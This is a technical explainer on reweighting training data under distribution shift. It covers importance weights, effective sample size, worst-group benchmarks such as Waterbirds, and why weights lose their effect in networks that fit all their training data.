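# Overfitting and optimisation problems when reweighting training data for distribution shift

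## Distribution shift, weights and constraints

Distribution shift is a mismatch between the data a machine-learning model is trained on and the data it is later used on. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) describes chest X-ray classifiers that relied on physical traces of the scanner and then failed at new hospitals. One standard correction is to give some training examples more weight than others, so that the training set resembles the data the model will be used on. The other is to add a statistical constraint, for example that the model's output should not depend on which scanner took the picture. The mathematical justification for both corrections assumes unlimited data and an optimiser that always finds the best model, and neither assumption holds for large neural networks.

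### Average loss and three kinds of shift

Nearly all supervised learning is some form of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Given n training examples, each an input x with a label y, ERM picks the model h with the lowest average loss,

(1/n) Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where the loss ℓ is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Write p(x, y) for the distribution that produced the training examples and q(x, y) for the target distribution, the one that matters in use. For any fixed model the training average is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss under p. If p and q are the same, that is what one wants. If they differ, ERM minimises an average over the wrong population.

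The appropriate correction depends on the type of shift. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and label does not. For example, a pedestrian detector trained mostly on daytime photographs may be used at night. Under label shift, the mix of labels changes but the inputs within each label look the same, as when a diagnostic model trained in a quiet season is used in an epidemic, with many more sick patients but the same symptoms. Under subpopulation shift, training and target data contain the same groups in different proportions. This happens when a speech recogniser trained on recordings that are nine-tenths one accent is used in a region where most people have another. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, distinguish subpopulation shift from domain generalisation, where the target contains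 environments that never appeared in training. The types can overlap, since a change in group proportions may also change the proportions of the labels.

### Importance weighting

The importance weight of an example is its probability under the target distribution divided by its probability under the training distribution, w(x, y) = q(x, y) / p(x, y). Weighted ERM multiplies each example's loss by its weight before averaging. The justification takes two lines. The expected weighted loss on training data is

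Σ p(x, y) · [q(x, y) / p(x, y)] · ℓ(h(x), y)
= Σ q(x, y) · ℓ(h(x), y),

with the sum running over all possible examples (an integral, if x is continuous). The training probability cancels, and what remains is the expected loss on the target. Under covariate shift the weight simplifies to q(x)/p(x), and under label shift to q(y)/p(y). For subpopulation shift it is the group's target share divided by its training share.

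The cancellation requires p(x, y) to be above zero wherever q(x, y) is. If the target contains something the training data could never have contained, as is often the case in domain generalisation, there is no example to weight. The weights also have to be known. With labelled groups, one can calculate them by counting, but for high-dimensional inputs such as images, one has to estimate the ratio of two densities. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) notes that these estimates deteriorate badly when the two distributions are far apart, which is when the correction matters most. Finally, the sample has to be large, because an unbiased estimate is right only on average over many hypothetical training sets. A few heavily weighted examples may dominate the sum in any one training set, so the estimate can be far off.

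The identity also requires the model to be fixed before anyone looks at the sample. Training selects a model because its loss on that sample is low, so the selected model's weighted training loss tends to underestimate its expected loss. Kimura and Hino cite experiments by Kouw and Loog (2016) in which importance-weighted estimates consistently fell below the true expected error. The gap is slight for a small model trained on a lot of data, but it can be nearly the whole error for a network that can fit every training example.

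Weights are not always needed, even under distribution shift. *Improving Predictive Inference Under Covariate Shift by Weighting the Log-Likelihood Function* (Hidetoshi Shimodaira, 2000), which introduced weighted training for covariate shift, showed that a correctly specified model does not need them in the limit of infinite data. A model is correctly specified if some setting of its parameters reproduces the true probability of each label given each input. Under the usual logarithmic loss, that setting is the best at every input, so it remains the best however the inputs are reweighted. Ordinary ERM will find it given enough data that cover the target, and weights then only add noise. If the model is misspecified, it will make errors at some inputs, and the weights determine where.

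Large neural networks may still need weights, even though they can represent almost any function. Their flexibility removes the misspecification, but they still learn from a finite sample, which they can fit in many ways, most of which do not match the true relation. Kimura and Hino also cite Gogolashvili and colleagues (2023), who show that even non-parametric models, whose complexity can grow with the data, need weights when they are misspecified.

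### Constraints as penalties

A statistical constraint is a condition on the model's outputs across groups or environments. Since neural-network training handles a single number to minimise much more easily than a list of conditions, practitioners usually turn the constraint into a penalty and minimise

L(h) + λ · Ω(h).

Here L is the average loss, weighted or not. The penalty Ω is zero when the constraint holds and grows as the model violates it. The practitioner chooses λ, which sets how strongly violations are penalised. At λ = 0 this is plain ERM. As λ grows, training sacrifices more accuracy to satisfy the constraint. For example, suppose a model should tell two kinds of bird apart in photographs without relying on the background. Ω could then be the squared difference, among birds with the same label, between the model's average outputs on two backgrounds.

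Both L and Ω are averages over training examples, so the caveat about selected models applies to the penalty as well: a value of zero on the training set is a fact about the training set. (Many papers also speak of an ℓ2 penalty, a term that grows with the size of the network's parameters. That is a form of regularisation, a brake on how closely the model fits, and it involves no groups.)

### Waterbirds and three other benchmarks

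The bird example is a real dataset called Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs in an existing collection and pasting them onto new scenes. The label is waterbird or landbird, with seabirds and waterfowl counting as waterbirds. The attribute is the background, which is either water (ocean or lake) or land (forest). In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land.

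Here, as in most of this literature, a group is the set of examples that share a label and an attribute, which makes four groups. Sagawa and colleagues report 4,795 training images, with 56 in the smallest group. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) lists the sizes of all four groups, which agree with both figures. The weights in the table are the importance weights for a target distribution in which the four groups are equally common.

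| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Weight | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 0.34 | 2,225 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 6.5 | 2,225 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 21.4 | 642 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 1.1 | 642 |

The background is a spurious feature, meaning it predicts the label in the training data but may not in the target data. The bird is the core feature. A classifier that used only the background would get 95% of the training images right, but every image in the two small groups wrong. On the test set, where each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, it would score 50%. Average accuracy on data like the training set hides this failure, so researchers report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, which is zero for this classifier.

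Waterbirds has known faults. Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022) found in *MaskTune* that some background scenes already contained birds, so an image labelled landbird might show both kinds, and that some landbirds were labelled as waterbirds because of similar species names. A species list in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) marks the Eastern Towhee, the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood Pewee as water birds. All three are land birds whose names contain the letters "tern", and terns are among the seabirds in the definition that Sagawa and colleagues used. If the list follows the Waterbirds labels, a text search that matched "tern" inside longer words would explain the errors.

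After removing the double images and correcting the labels, Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 80.8% for ordinary ERM, compared with the 60% that Sagawa and colleagues had reported on the original data. The figures come from different papers and training runs, so the label errors may not account for the whole difference, but bad labelling may explain a good part of the apparent reliance on backgrounds. Most later work, including that of Hill and colleagues, keeps the uncorrected labels so that results stay comparable.

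Three more datasets recur beside it:

- CelebA has 162,770 training photographs of celebrities' faces, with blond or not blond as the label and gender as the attribute; only 1,387 of the pictures show blond men.
- CivilComments consists of online comments labelled toxic or not, and the attribute is whether a comment mentions a demographic identity such as a race, gender or religion.
- MultiNLI consists of pairs of sentences, where the model must decide whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither, and the attribute is the presence of negation words, which are common in the contradictions.

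The validation and test sets in Waterbirds are much better balanced than its training set, because Sagawa and colleagues could make as many images of the rare combinations as they needed. In the other three datasets, the held-out data have about the same mix of groups as the training data, and the shift comes only from the decision to score the worst group. This difference affects how to read results on Waterbirds.

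The four benchmarks also do not measure quite the same thing. Bell and colleagues trained one model by ERM and another with weights inversely proportional to group size, and compared the probabilities that the two gave to the correct labels in the worst test group. The logarithm of the ratio is 2.39 on CelebA, 1.32 on Waterbirds and 1.00 on CivilComments, so the weighted model does better on that group in all three. On MultiNLI it is −0.15. The spurious feature does not seem to be the main source of difficulty there, and Bell and colleagues found that MultiNLI's ranking of methods did not agree with those of similar benchmarks in the way a valid test's should. They also found that the best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark, so success on Waterbirds alone is weak evidence that a method works elsewhere.

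### Overfitting, optimisation failure and the wrong objective

When a correction disappoints, the usual report is a single number, a low worst-group accuracy on test data. Quite different faults can produce it. For weighted ERM a little bookkeeping separates them. Let T be the trained model's loss on the target, N the corrected objective evaluated on fresh data from the training distribution, C the same objective on the training examples, and M the lowest value that any setting of the network's parameters could reach on those examples. Then

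T = (T − N) + (N − C) + (C − M) + M.

Overfitting means that N − C is large, so the corrected objective is low on the training data but high on new data. Sagawa and colleagues found a case of overfitting alone when they trained on CelebA with group DRO, a method that minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest loss. Training accuracy reached 100% even in the worst group, so the correction had succeeded completely, judged by the training set. But worst-group accuracy on test data was 41.1%, the same as ERM had achieved without any correction.

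Optimisation failure is a large C − M, meaning that the objective stays high even on the training examples, although the network has parameter settings that would lower it. A high objective isn't enough to establish this, because mislabelled images or a constraint that conflicts with accuracy can make the lowest achievable value high. Establishing an optimisation failure requires reaching a lower value, for instance by training the same network for longer or from another starting point. Hill and colleagues show that worst-group test accuracy on CelebA falls steeply during training with reweighted groups, and for the related case of reweighted classes they blame the optimisation dynamics of ERM. They may be right about the cause, but overfitting can also make test accuracy fall during training, so the training objective is needed to distinguish the two.

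The distinction matters in practice because the two problems need opposite remedies. Stopping early or constraining the parameters can help a model that overfits, but it usually makes a model worse if it has not yet lowered its objective.

The remaining term is T − N, the gap between the corrected objective and the loss one cares about. If someone chose the wrong weights or the wrong constraint, the model can still fail even when the optimiser minimises the objective perfectly and the result carries over to new data. Plain ERM under strong regularisation is an example. On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues' strongly regularised ERM model classified 97.6% of the training images correctly but only 35.7% of those in its worst group. The model was trained to minimise average loss, which a group with 1.2% of the weight hardly affects, so the low figure is not a sign of poor optimisation.

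Equal group weights may not be the right ones for good performance in the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues prove that suitable weights exist when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys), but finding them is as hard as solving the worst-group problem directly. Suitable weights may not exist for non-convex losses, which neural networks have. The paper's counterexample has two data points and one parameter. Some value of the parameter keeps the loss on both points at or below 0.6, but for any choice of weights, minimising the weighted loss gives a value at which one of the points has a loss of 1.0.

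It is just as easy to choose the wrong constraint. In the Waterbirds training set, 85% of the pictures with a water background show waterbirds, against under 2% of those with a land background. Suppose the penalty described earlier required the average output to be equal on the two backgrounds across all birds, instead of among birds with the same label. A classifier that identified every bird correctly would then violate the constraint badly, and a larger λ would push the model further from that classifier.

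## Heavy weights and the loss of effective data

Under the Waterbirds importance weights, 56 photographs of waterbirds on land carry as much total weight as 3,498 photographs of landbirds on land. If a few of the 56 are unusual, the model will fit their peculiarities, and its weighted loss will be lower on the training images than on new ones. This is the oldest form of overfitting under reweighting, and it occurs in models with only a handful of parameters and even when the weights are exactly right.

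### Effective sample size

Effective sample size expresses the damage as a number of examples. For weights w₁, ..., wₙ it is

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²,

which is roughly the number of equally weighted examples that would give the same precision. The formula comes from the variance of an average. If the losses are independent and each has variance σ², their weighted average has variance σ² Σ wᵢ² / (Σ wᵢ)². A plain average of k losses has variance σ²/k. Setting the two equal gives k = n_eff. With equal weights n_eff is simply n, and if one example has nearly all the weight it is close to 1.

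The four Waterbirds weights are about 0.34, 6.5, 21.4 and 1.13. Over the 4,795 training images, the weights add up to 4,795 and their squares to about 35,240, which gives an effective sample size of about 652. The 56 waterbirds on land supply 73% of the sum of squares. Unlimited images in the other three groups would raise the effective sample size to at most 896, while another 56 waterbirds on land would raise it to about 1,026.

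Even an effective sample size of 652 overstates how much data the model has for learning what waterbirds on land look like. That figure describes the precision of an average over all four groups, but the model has only 56 such images, whatever their weight. The formula also doesn't account for the losses, so if the model's loss varies much more in one group than in another, the true precision will differ from what n_eff indicates.

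### The bound of Cortes, Mansour and Mohri

The calculation so far concerns a fixed model, whereas training picks the model that looks best on the sample. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, prove a guarantee that allows for this choice. Suppose that training chooses among K candidate models, that losses lie between 0 and 1, and that no importance weight exceeds w_max. Let R(h) be the loss of model h on the target and R̂(h) its weighted loss on n training examples. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate satisfies

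R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + 2·w_max·c / (3n) + √(2·E[w²]·c / n),

where c = log K + log(1/δ).

E[w²] is the second moment of the weights, which is the average of their squares under the training distribution. Importance weights average 1, so their second moment is 1 plus their variance. In a large sample, n/E[w²] is close to n_eff, so the last term is about √(2c/n_eff). The weights therefore loosen the guarantee about as much as shrinking the sample to its effective size would. For a million candidate models and 95% confidence, the two added terms total about 0.28 on Waterbirds. With equal weights they would total 0.09, but the guarantee would cover only the loss on the training distribution.

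A large network has so many possible parameter settings that the right-hand side far exceeds 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. But the error itself, not just the bound, depends on the second moment. Cortes and colleagues also show that, under mild conditions, there is a small, fixed probability that some candidate's weighted training loss is wrong by at least √((E[w²] − 1)/(4n)).

They prove a weaker guarantee for weights that have no upper limit but do have a finite second moment. Their example without a finite second moment uses two normal distributions with the same mean, where the training inputs have a standard deviation of 1 and the target inputs one of 10. The training data cover the middle of the target, but the most extreme of n training points lies about √(2 log n) from the mean and has a weight of the order of n^0.99. The largest weight therefore grows almost as fast as the sample,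 so collecting more data does not dilute it.

For normal distributions, the second moment of the weights is finite only if the training standard deviation is more than about 0.71 times the target standard deviation. Cortes and colleagues simulated both sides of this threshold with a very small model, a line tangent to a circle, in which training chooses little except the line's angle. The weighted fit succeeded fairly quickly at a ratio of 0.75, but at 0.3 its test error was still near 50%, no better than guessing, with 5,000 training examples.

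### Clipping, flattening and normalising

The usual remedies make the weights less extreme. Clipping replaces every weight above a cap with the cap. Flattening raises each weight to a power α between 0 and 1, where α = 1 gives the importance weights and α = 0 gives plain ERM. Kimura and Hino describe a third option, the relative weight q / ((1 − β)p + βq), which mixes some of the target density q into the denominator and cannot exceed 1/β.

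All three accept bias in exchange for lower variance. The bias is easy to see in Waterbirds because every image in a group has the same weight. Any altered set of weights is therefore the correct set for some other mix of groups. If the target has four equal groups, waterbirds on land should have 25% of the total weight.

| Weights | Effective sample size | Share of weight on waterbirds on land |
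|---|---|---|
| Equal (plain ERM) | 4,795 | 1.2% |
| Square root of importance weights | 3,176 | 6.6% |
| Relative weights, β = 0.1 | 1,689 | 10.9% |
| Importance weights capped at 10 | 1,138 | 13.5% |
| Importance weights | 652 | 25.0% |

Self-normalisation divides the weighted sum of losses by the sum of the weights instead of by n. The resulting estimate is a ratio of two random quantities, so it is slightly biased in any finite sample, but it varies less when the weights happen to add up to far more or far less than n. This is useful for estimating a model's loss on the target distribution. It does little for training, because dividing the weighted loss by one number does not change which model minimises it, though it does change the balance between the loss and any penalty in the objective. Self-normalisation also leaves the effective sample size unchanged. Cortes and colleagues give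 a case in which the training and target inputs are so far apart that nearly all the weights in the sample are negligible. Normalising restores their total, but the largest weight is then greater than all the others combined.

They also warn that clipping does not always improve performance. None of these remedies comes with a rule for how strongly to apply it. For example, capping weights at 10 is no better justified than capping them at 5.

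### The best weights for a limited sample

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Importance Weighting in the Presence of Sub-population Shifts*, argue that when data are limited, the aim should usually be to minimise the fitted model's loss on the target distribution, not to keep the training objective unbiased. A noisy unbiased objective can produce a worse model than a less noisy one with some bias.

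They work out the best weights for a linear regression with two groups. Both groups have the same slopes on d features, but their intercepts differ, a₁ for group 1 and a₀ for group 0, and the model has to use a single intercept. Group 1 makes up a share p_tr of the training data and p_te of the target, and the weights give it a share p of the total weight. If the noise has variance σ² and n is large, the expected squared error on the target is approximately

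(p_te(1 − p)² + (1 − p_te)p²)·(a₁ − a₀)²
+ σ²·(p²/p_tr + (1 − p)²/(1 − p_tr))·(d + 1)/n
+ σ².

The first line is the cost of using one intercept for two groups, and it is lowest at p = p_te, which corresponds to importance weighting. The second line is the variance due to the limited sample. It equals σ²(d + 1)/n_eff and is lowest at p = p_tr, with no weighting at all. The total is lowest at

p* = (p_te + η·p_tr) / (1 + η), with η = σ²(d + 1) / (n(a₁ − a₀)²·p_tr(1 − p_tr)).

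The best share therefore lies between the target share and the training share. It moves towards the target share as n grows, and towards the training share if the model has more features, one group is rarer or the groups are more alike. With 1,000 examples, 49 features, σ² = 1, intercepts that differ by 1, and a group that makes up 10% of the training data and 50% of the target, the formula gives a best share of 36%. The error above the unavoidable noise is 0.36, compared with 0.39 for importance weights and 0.46 for no weights. With 10,000 examples the best share is 48%, so importance weights, which give the group a 50% share, are already close to the best.

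Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, find the same compromise between target and training mix for regularised models with convex losses, by minimising an upper bound on the error. They tested it on Adult, a dataset for predicting from census records who earns over $50,000. In the harshest test, which used a linear model with five input features, women were 1% of the training data and half of the target. A training set of 500 then contains about five women, and importance weights cut the effective sample size to about 20. Accuracy was 81.3% with importance weights, which correct fully for the shift, 82.1% with no weights, and 82.3% with an intermediate share that cross-validation selected. The standard deviation across 20 runs was 2.2 points with importance weights and about half a point with either alternative. The intermediate share's advantage over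 no weighting is too small to matter much, and it disappeared with 200 training examples.

In larger problems nobody knows the constants in these formulas, so Holstege and colleagues learn the weights. They set aside part of the data as a validation set and start from the importance weights. At each step they fit the model with the current group weights, then calculate how a small change in each weight would alter the fitted parameters and therefore the importance-weighted loss on the validation set. They adjust the weights in the direction that lowers this loss and refit. Four groups need only four weights, which limits overfitting to the validation set but doesn't eliminate it, since the validation loss also relies on heavily weighted examples. If the 1,199 validation images in Waterbirds had the same group proportions as the training set, they would include about 14 waterbirds on land.

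In their experiments, they refit only the last layer of a trained network, with a regularising penalty. Example weights still have an effect in this setting, but that effect fades in networks that fit every training example. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over five runs, for two of the five methods they tried. For group DRO, the optimised version learns weights that minimise the worst group's validation loss.

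| Dataset | Weighted ERM, standard weights | Weighted ERM, optimised | Group DRO, standard | Group DRO, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 82.6% | 85.4% | 84.3% | 88.5% |
| CelebA | 85.7% | 87.0% | 85.3% | 89.7% |
| MultiNLI (two-class version) | 72.1% | 76.1% | 75.7% | 76.4% |

In 12 of 15 cases (five methods on three datasets), the measure that the weights were meant to improve rose significantly at the lenient 10% level. The three exceptions were all on CelebA. One was Just Train Twice, which gives extra weight to examples that a first model misclassified. Its worst-group accuracy fell from 79.2% to 75.6%. The learned weights did not improve it on the validation data either, so Holstege and colleagues conclude that their procedure failed to find weights as good as those from a simple grid search, which is an optimisation failure rather than overfitting. Another was a method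 that discards examples from the large groups. Its average accuracy over the groups barely changed, but its worst-group accuracy fell from 87.6% to 83.3%.

The theory predicts that optimising the weights matters most when data are scarce. CelebA loses about the same fraction of its data to weighting as Waterbirds does, but its 162,770 images still give an effective sample size of about 20,200, and optimising the weights improved weighted ERM less than it did on Waterbirds. When Holstege and colleagues shrank CelebA, the gain grew until about a tenth of the data remained. It was smaller at a twentieth, probably because the validation set had become too small to choose weights reliably.

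A finer-grained approach gives every training example its own weight. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) does this with influence functions, which estimate how the validation loss would change if one training example were given slightly more weight. The method needs group labels only for the validation data, which it uses to set the weights, whereas most related methods train on those data directly. But it has thousands of adjustable weights instead of four, which gives it more ways to fit noise in a small validation set.

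### When the weights are estimated

Without labelled groups, one has to estimate the density ratio from samples of the training and target distributions. Kernel mean matching, a method Kimura and Hino survey, chooses weights so that the functions in a very large family have matching averages over the weighted training examples and the target sample. Other methods fit a formula for the ratio itself, for instance by least squares.

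Estimating the weights adds further error. If ŵᵢ is the estimate of wᵢ and ℓᵢ is the loss on example i, the training objective is off by the average of (ŵᵢ − wᵢ)ℓᵢ. Heavy weights are especially hard to estimate because they belong to regions where training examples are rare. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (2023) notes that no unbiased estimator of importance weights is known. With estimated weights, the weighted loss is at best consistent, meaning that it approaches the target loss as the samples grow.

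Fang, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Deep Learning under Distribution Shift*, describe a further difficulty with images, which they call a circular dependency. The weight is a function of the whole image and its label, so estimating it is not necessarily easier than classifying the image. The natural shortcut is to estimate the weight from the features that a trained classifier computes, which are far fewer than the pixels. They prove that this gives the correct weights if the features preserve all the information in the image and label. But a classifier's features come close to that only if the classifier is already good on the target, and training such a classifier requires good weights.

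One approach is to train a classifier without weights, use its features to estimate the weights once, and then train again with those weights. But the first classifier's features suit the training distribution, which biases the weights. Fang and colleagues instead re-estimate the weights throughout training. For each small batch of training examples, their method runs the current network on the batch and on a few labelled examples from the target distribution, and finds weights that make the two sets of losses match. It then updates the network with those weights, which only have to be right for the current model rather than for every possible one.

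They tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, after changing 40% of the training labels at random. Weights estimated from raw pixels gave a test accuracy of 44.3%. Weights estimated once from a trained network gave 65.6% when based on its features and 76.4% when based on its losses. Re-estimating the weights from the losses throughout training gave 80.4%. Most of the improvement thus came from using a trained network, and less from re-estimating the weights during training.

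*Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) speeds up the method by making a small adjustment to the previous weights in each batch instead of repeating the full matching calculation. It also allows other measures of mismatch between the two sets. The faster version is practical for ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With 40% of the labels wrong, accuracy rose from 57.7% without weights to between 63.3% and 65.9%, depending on the measure.

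Wrong labels are an easy test of weighting, though. The correct weight is zero for a mislabelled image and the same for every correctly labelled one. At 40% noise, the effective sample size is therefore still 60% of the actual one, and there is no small group of heavily weighted examples to overfit.

Fang and colleagues (2020) tested heavy weights on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They made two of the ten classes 100 times rarer than the others, which reduces the effective sample size under the true weights to 6% of the actual size. Test accuracy was 83.5% with no weights, 83.3% with the true weights and 84.0% with estimated weights. With those two classes 200 times rarer, the figures were 79.1%, 80.2% and 81.4%. Most of these gaps are no larger than the variation between runs, so they do not show that estimated weights are better than true ones. But even under a severe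 shift, the true weights improved accuracy by at most about one percentage point. The small effective sample may be the reason, or the network may have fitted its training data so closely that the weights hardly mattered.

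## Why weights lose their effect when a model fits all its training data

When a model cannot fit every training example, the weights determine where it makes its errors. A network that interpolates, or fits every training example, has no training errors to move. The same models can bring both the weighted and unweighted losses as close to zero as desired, so the weights do not favour one of these models over another. The algorithm's implicit bias, its tendency to reach one particular solution among the many that fit the data, determines which model training produces.

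### The max-margin argument

For linear classifiers with two labels, +1 and −1, the implicit bias is known exactly. Suppose the model gives each input a score f(x) and predicts +1 when the score is positive. The margin of a training example is its label times its score, y·f(x), which is positive if the model classifies the example correctly. The argument has four premises:

1. The model can separate the training data, so that every margin is positive.
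2. The loss has an exponential tail, which means that at a large margin m it shrinks like e^(−m). The logistic loss has such a tail, and so does cross-entropy, the usual loss for neural-network classifiers.
3. The training algorithm is gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest.
4. Training runs long enough.

The model approaches the max-margin classifier, the separating boundary whose distance to the nearest training example is largest. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved this for unweighted training from any starting point. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that the limit is the same for any weights between fixed positive bounds.

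The proof relies on the fact that no finite parameters minimise the loss. Once a linear model separates the data, doubling its parameters doubles every margin and lowers the loss, so gradient descent enlarges the parameters forever. Only their direction affects the predictions. Each example's influence on that direction is proportional to e^(−m), where m is the example's margin, so an example with a margin of 20 has about 22,000 times as much influence as one with a margin of 30. As the margins grow, the examples nearest the boundary come to outweigh all the others, and those examples define the max-margin classifier.

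Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022) explain why weights lose their effect in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* A weight of 3 is equivalent to including the example three times, and extra copies of a point do not change which boundary is farthest from its nearest point. For weights that are not whole numbers, the weighted loss w·e^(−m), where w is the example's weight and m is its margin, equals e^(−(m − ln w)). A weight of 100 is therefore equivalent to subtracting 4.6 from the example's margin. Because the margins grow without limit, this fixed subtraction becomes negligible.

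Weights do affect the speed of convergence. Xu and colleagues show that after t steps the gap between the model's direction and the max-margin direction is at most a constant times

(log n + D + M) / (γ·log t).

Here n is the number of examples, every weight lies between 1/M and M, and γ is the largest achievable margin. D measures how far the weights are from each example's importance in the max-margin solution, which depends only on the examples nearest the boundary. The weights appear only in the numerator, so they can slow or speed up convergence, but the gap still shrinks to zero.

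The result for nonlinear networks is weaker. It requires the network's output to scale as a power of its parameters, which rules out bias terms, and it concerns the minimiser of a loss with a penalty on parameter size. As that penalty shrinks to zero, the minimiser's smallest margin, relative to the size of its parameters, approaches the largest possible value for any bounded weights. But Soudry and colleagues note that a nonlinear network generally has many max-margin solutions. These can classify new inputs differently, and the theorem does not rule out that weights influence which one training reaches.

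### A two-point example

Two training points are enough to show the effect. One is at x = −1, with a negative label and weight 1. The other is at x = +1, with a positive label and weight w. The score is θx + b, so the boundary is at −b/θ and the margins are θ − b and θ + b. With exponential loss the training objective is

e^(−(θ − b)) + w·e^(−(θ + b)).

For a fixed θ, this is lowest at b = ½ ln w, which puts the boundary at −ln w / (2θ). For comparison, suppose the loss were 1 divided by the margin. The best boundary would then be at −(√w − 1)/(√w + 1), which does not depend on θ. With w = 100 the boundaries are:

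| θ | Exponential loss | Loss of 1/margin |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | −1.0 | −0.82 |
| 4.6 | −0.5 | −0.82 |
| 23 | −0.1 | −0.82 |

At θ = 2.3, the weight moves the exponential-loss boundary to the negative point. At θ = 23, the boundary is nearly back at zero, the max-margin position. The best b is 2.3 in all three rows, but the same shift in score moves the boundary less when θ is larger. With a loss of 1/margin, multiplying both margins by ten divides both terms of the objective by ten, so their ratio stays the same.

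The example also shows how much the argument depends on the fourth premise, because θ grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. If gradient descent starts from zero with a step size of 0.01, the boundary reaches about −0.5 after some 500 steps, but −0.1 only after around 50 billion.

### Experiments with deep networks

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether ordinary networks behave this way. They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, using 5,000 photographs of each and class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the network assigned more test pictures to the class with the heavier weight. This effect faded over 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data), and for most of the weights, the final share of pictures classified as dogs was indistinguishable from the share without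 weighting.

The 17 differently weighted models also agreed about individual pictures. On average, 82% of them gave a test picture the same label, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting points. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because each of the 17 was a majority vote over nine runs, which removes much of the random variation. Still, there is no sign that changing the weights altered the predictions more than changing the starting point did.

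The model may not have needed weights here, because cats and dogs are easy to tell apart and Shimodaira showed that a correctly specified model does not need them. Byrd and Lipton therefore flipped the labels of 5% of the training pictures in each class. A picture of a cat then had the label "dog" one time in twenty, so a classifier that minimised the expected weighted loss would call every picture a dog once dogs had more than 19 times the weight of cats. The network overfitted, fitting the wrong labels along with the right ones, and the weights still had little effect on its predictions.

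When Byrd and Lipton removed some of the training images of one class, the network favoured the other class on test data, and weighting the loss to compensate did not correct this.

However, the effect of weights often lasts longer than a normal training run. Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to recognise whether two sentences mean the same thing. The models with the most extreme weights took over 100 epochs to settle, whereas practitioners usually fine-tune BERT for three or four. In the image experiments, the predictions of differently weighted models began to converge only long after training accuracy had reached 100%. Weights therefore lose their effect only once training error is zero and the margins are large compared with the logarithms of the weights.

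One clear exception in the experiments was a residual network, a deeper design with shortcut connections between layers, where weights still affected the predictions after 1,000 epochs. The effect disappeared when Byrd and Lipton removed batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers. They could not explain this. Batch normalisation might have kept the parameters from growing, but those in the final layer were still large.

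Vo and Truong (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, repeated the cat-and-dog experiment with weights from 128:1 to 1:128 and three random seeds. By about epoch 230, every model classified half of the test pictures as dogs, the correct share.

They also trained two models on two interlocking crescents of points that no straight line can separate. A linear model's boundary still depended on the weights after 10,000 epochs, while a small neural network, which can separate the crescents, ended up making much the same predictions whatever the weights. The linear model's behaviour agrees with a result by Xu and colleagues that, when a linear model cannot separate the data, the part of the solution that balances conflicting examples converges to a finite value determined by the weights.

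Two other results from Vo and Truong are harder to use as evidence. When one crescent had ten times as many training points as the other, weights improved even the neural network after 10,000 epochs. But the learning rate was only about 0.0001, and the unweighted network was still misclassifying the smaller class, so training may not have run long enough. In a test of covariate shift with animals and vehicles, all the models scored about 50.3% on a two-class task. This is no better than guessing, so the test is weak evidence about weighting.

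### Weights that change during training

Group DRO and many related methods adjust the weights during training, giving more weight to examples or groups with high losses. Zhai and colleagues show that the argument mostly still applies when the weights change in this way. They consider any algorithm that gives each example a weight at each step and then takes a gradient step on the weighted loss. This class includes ERM, importance weighting and most versions of distributionally robust optimisation.

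The clearest case is a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than examples. The update at each step is

θ ← θ − η Σ qᵢ·(θ·xᵢ − yᵢ)·xᵢ,

where η is the step size and qᵢ is the current weight of example i. Every update is a sum of multiples of the training inputs. The weights change the multiples, but they cannot move the parameters in any direction outside the span of the inputs, which is the set of all such sums. If the n inputs are linearly independent, the span has n dimensions, and fitting the n labels exactly imposes n equations. Exactly one point reachable from the start satisfies them. So if the training error goes to zero, the final model depends on the starting point and the data but not on the weights (their Theorem 1).

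Suppose a linear model has one training input, (1, 1), with label 2, and its parameters start at (0, 0). The parameter settings (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) all fit the label, but every update is a multiple of (1, 1), so training can only end at (1, 1). A larger weight on this example makes each step longer without changing its direction.

Zhai and colleagues checked the result on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, using a linear model with 784 parameters. ERM, importance weighting and group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

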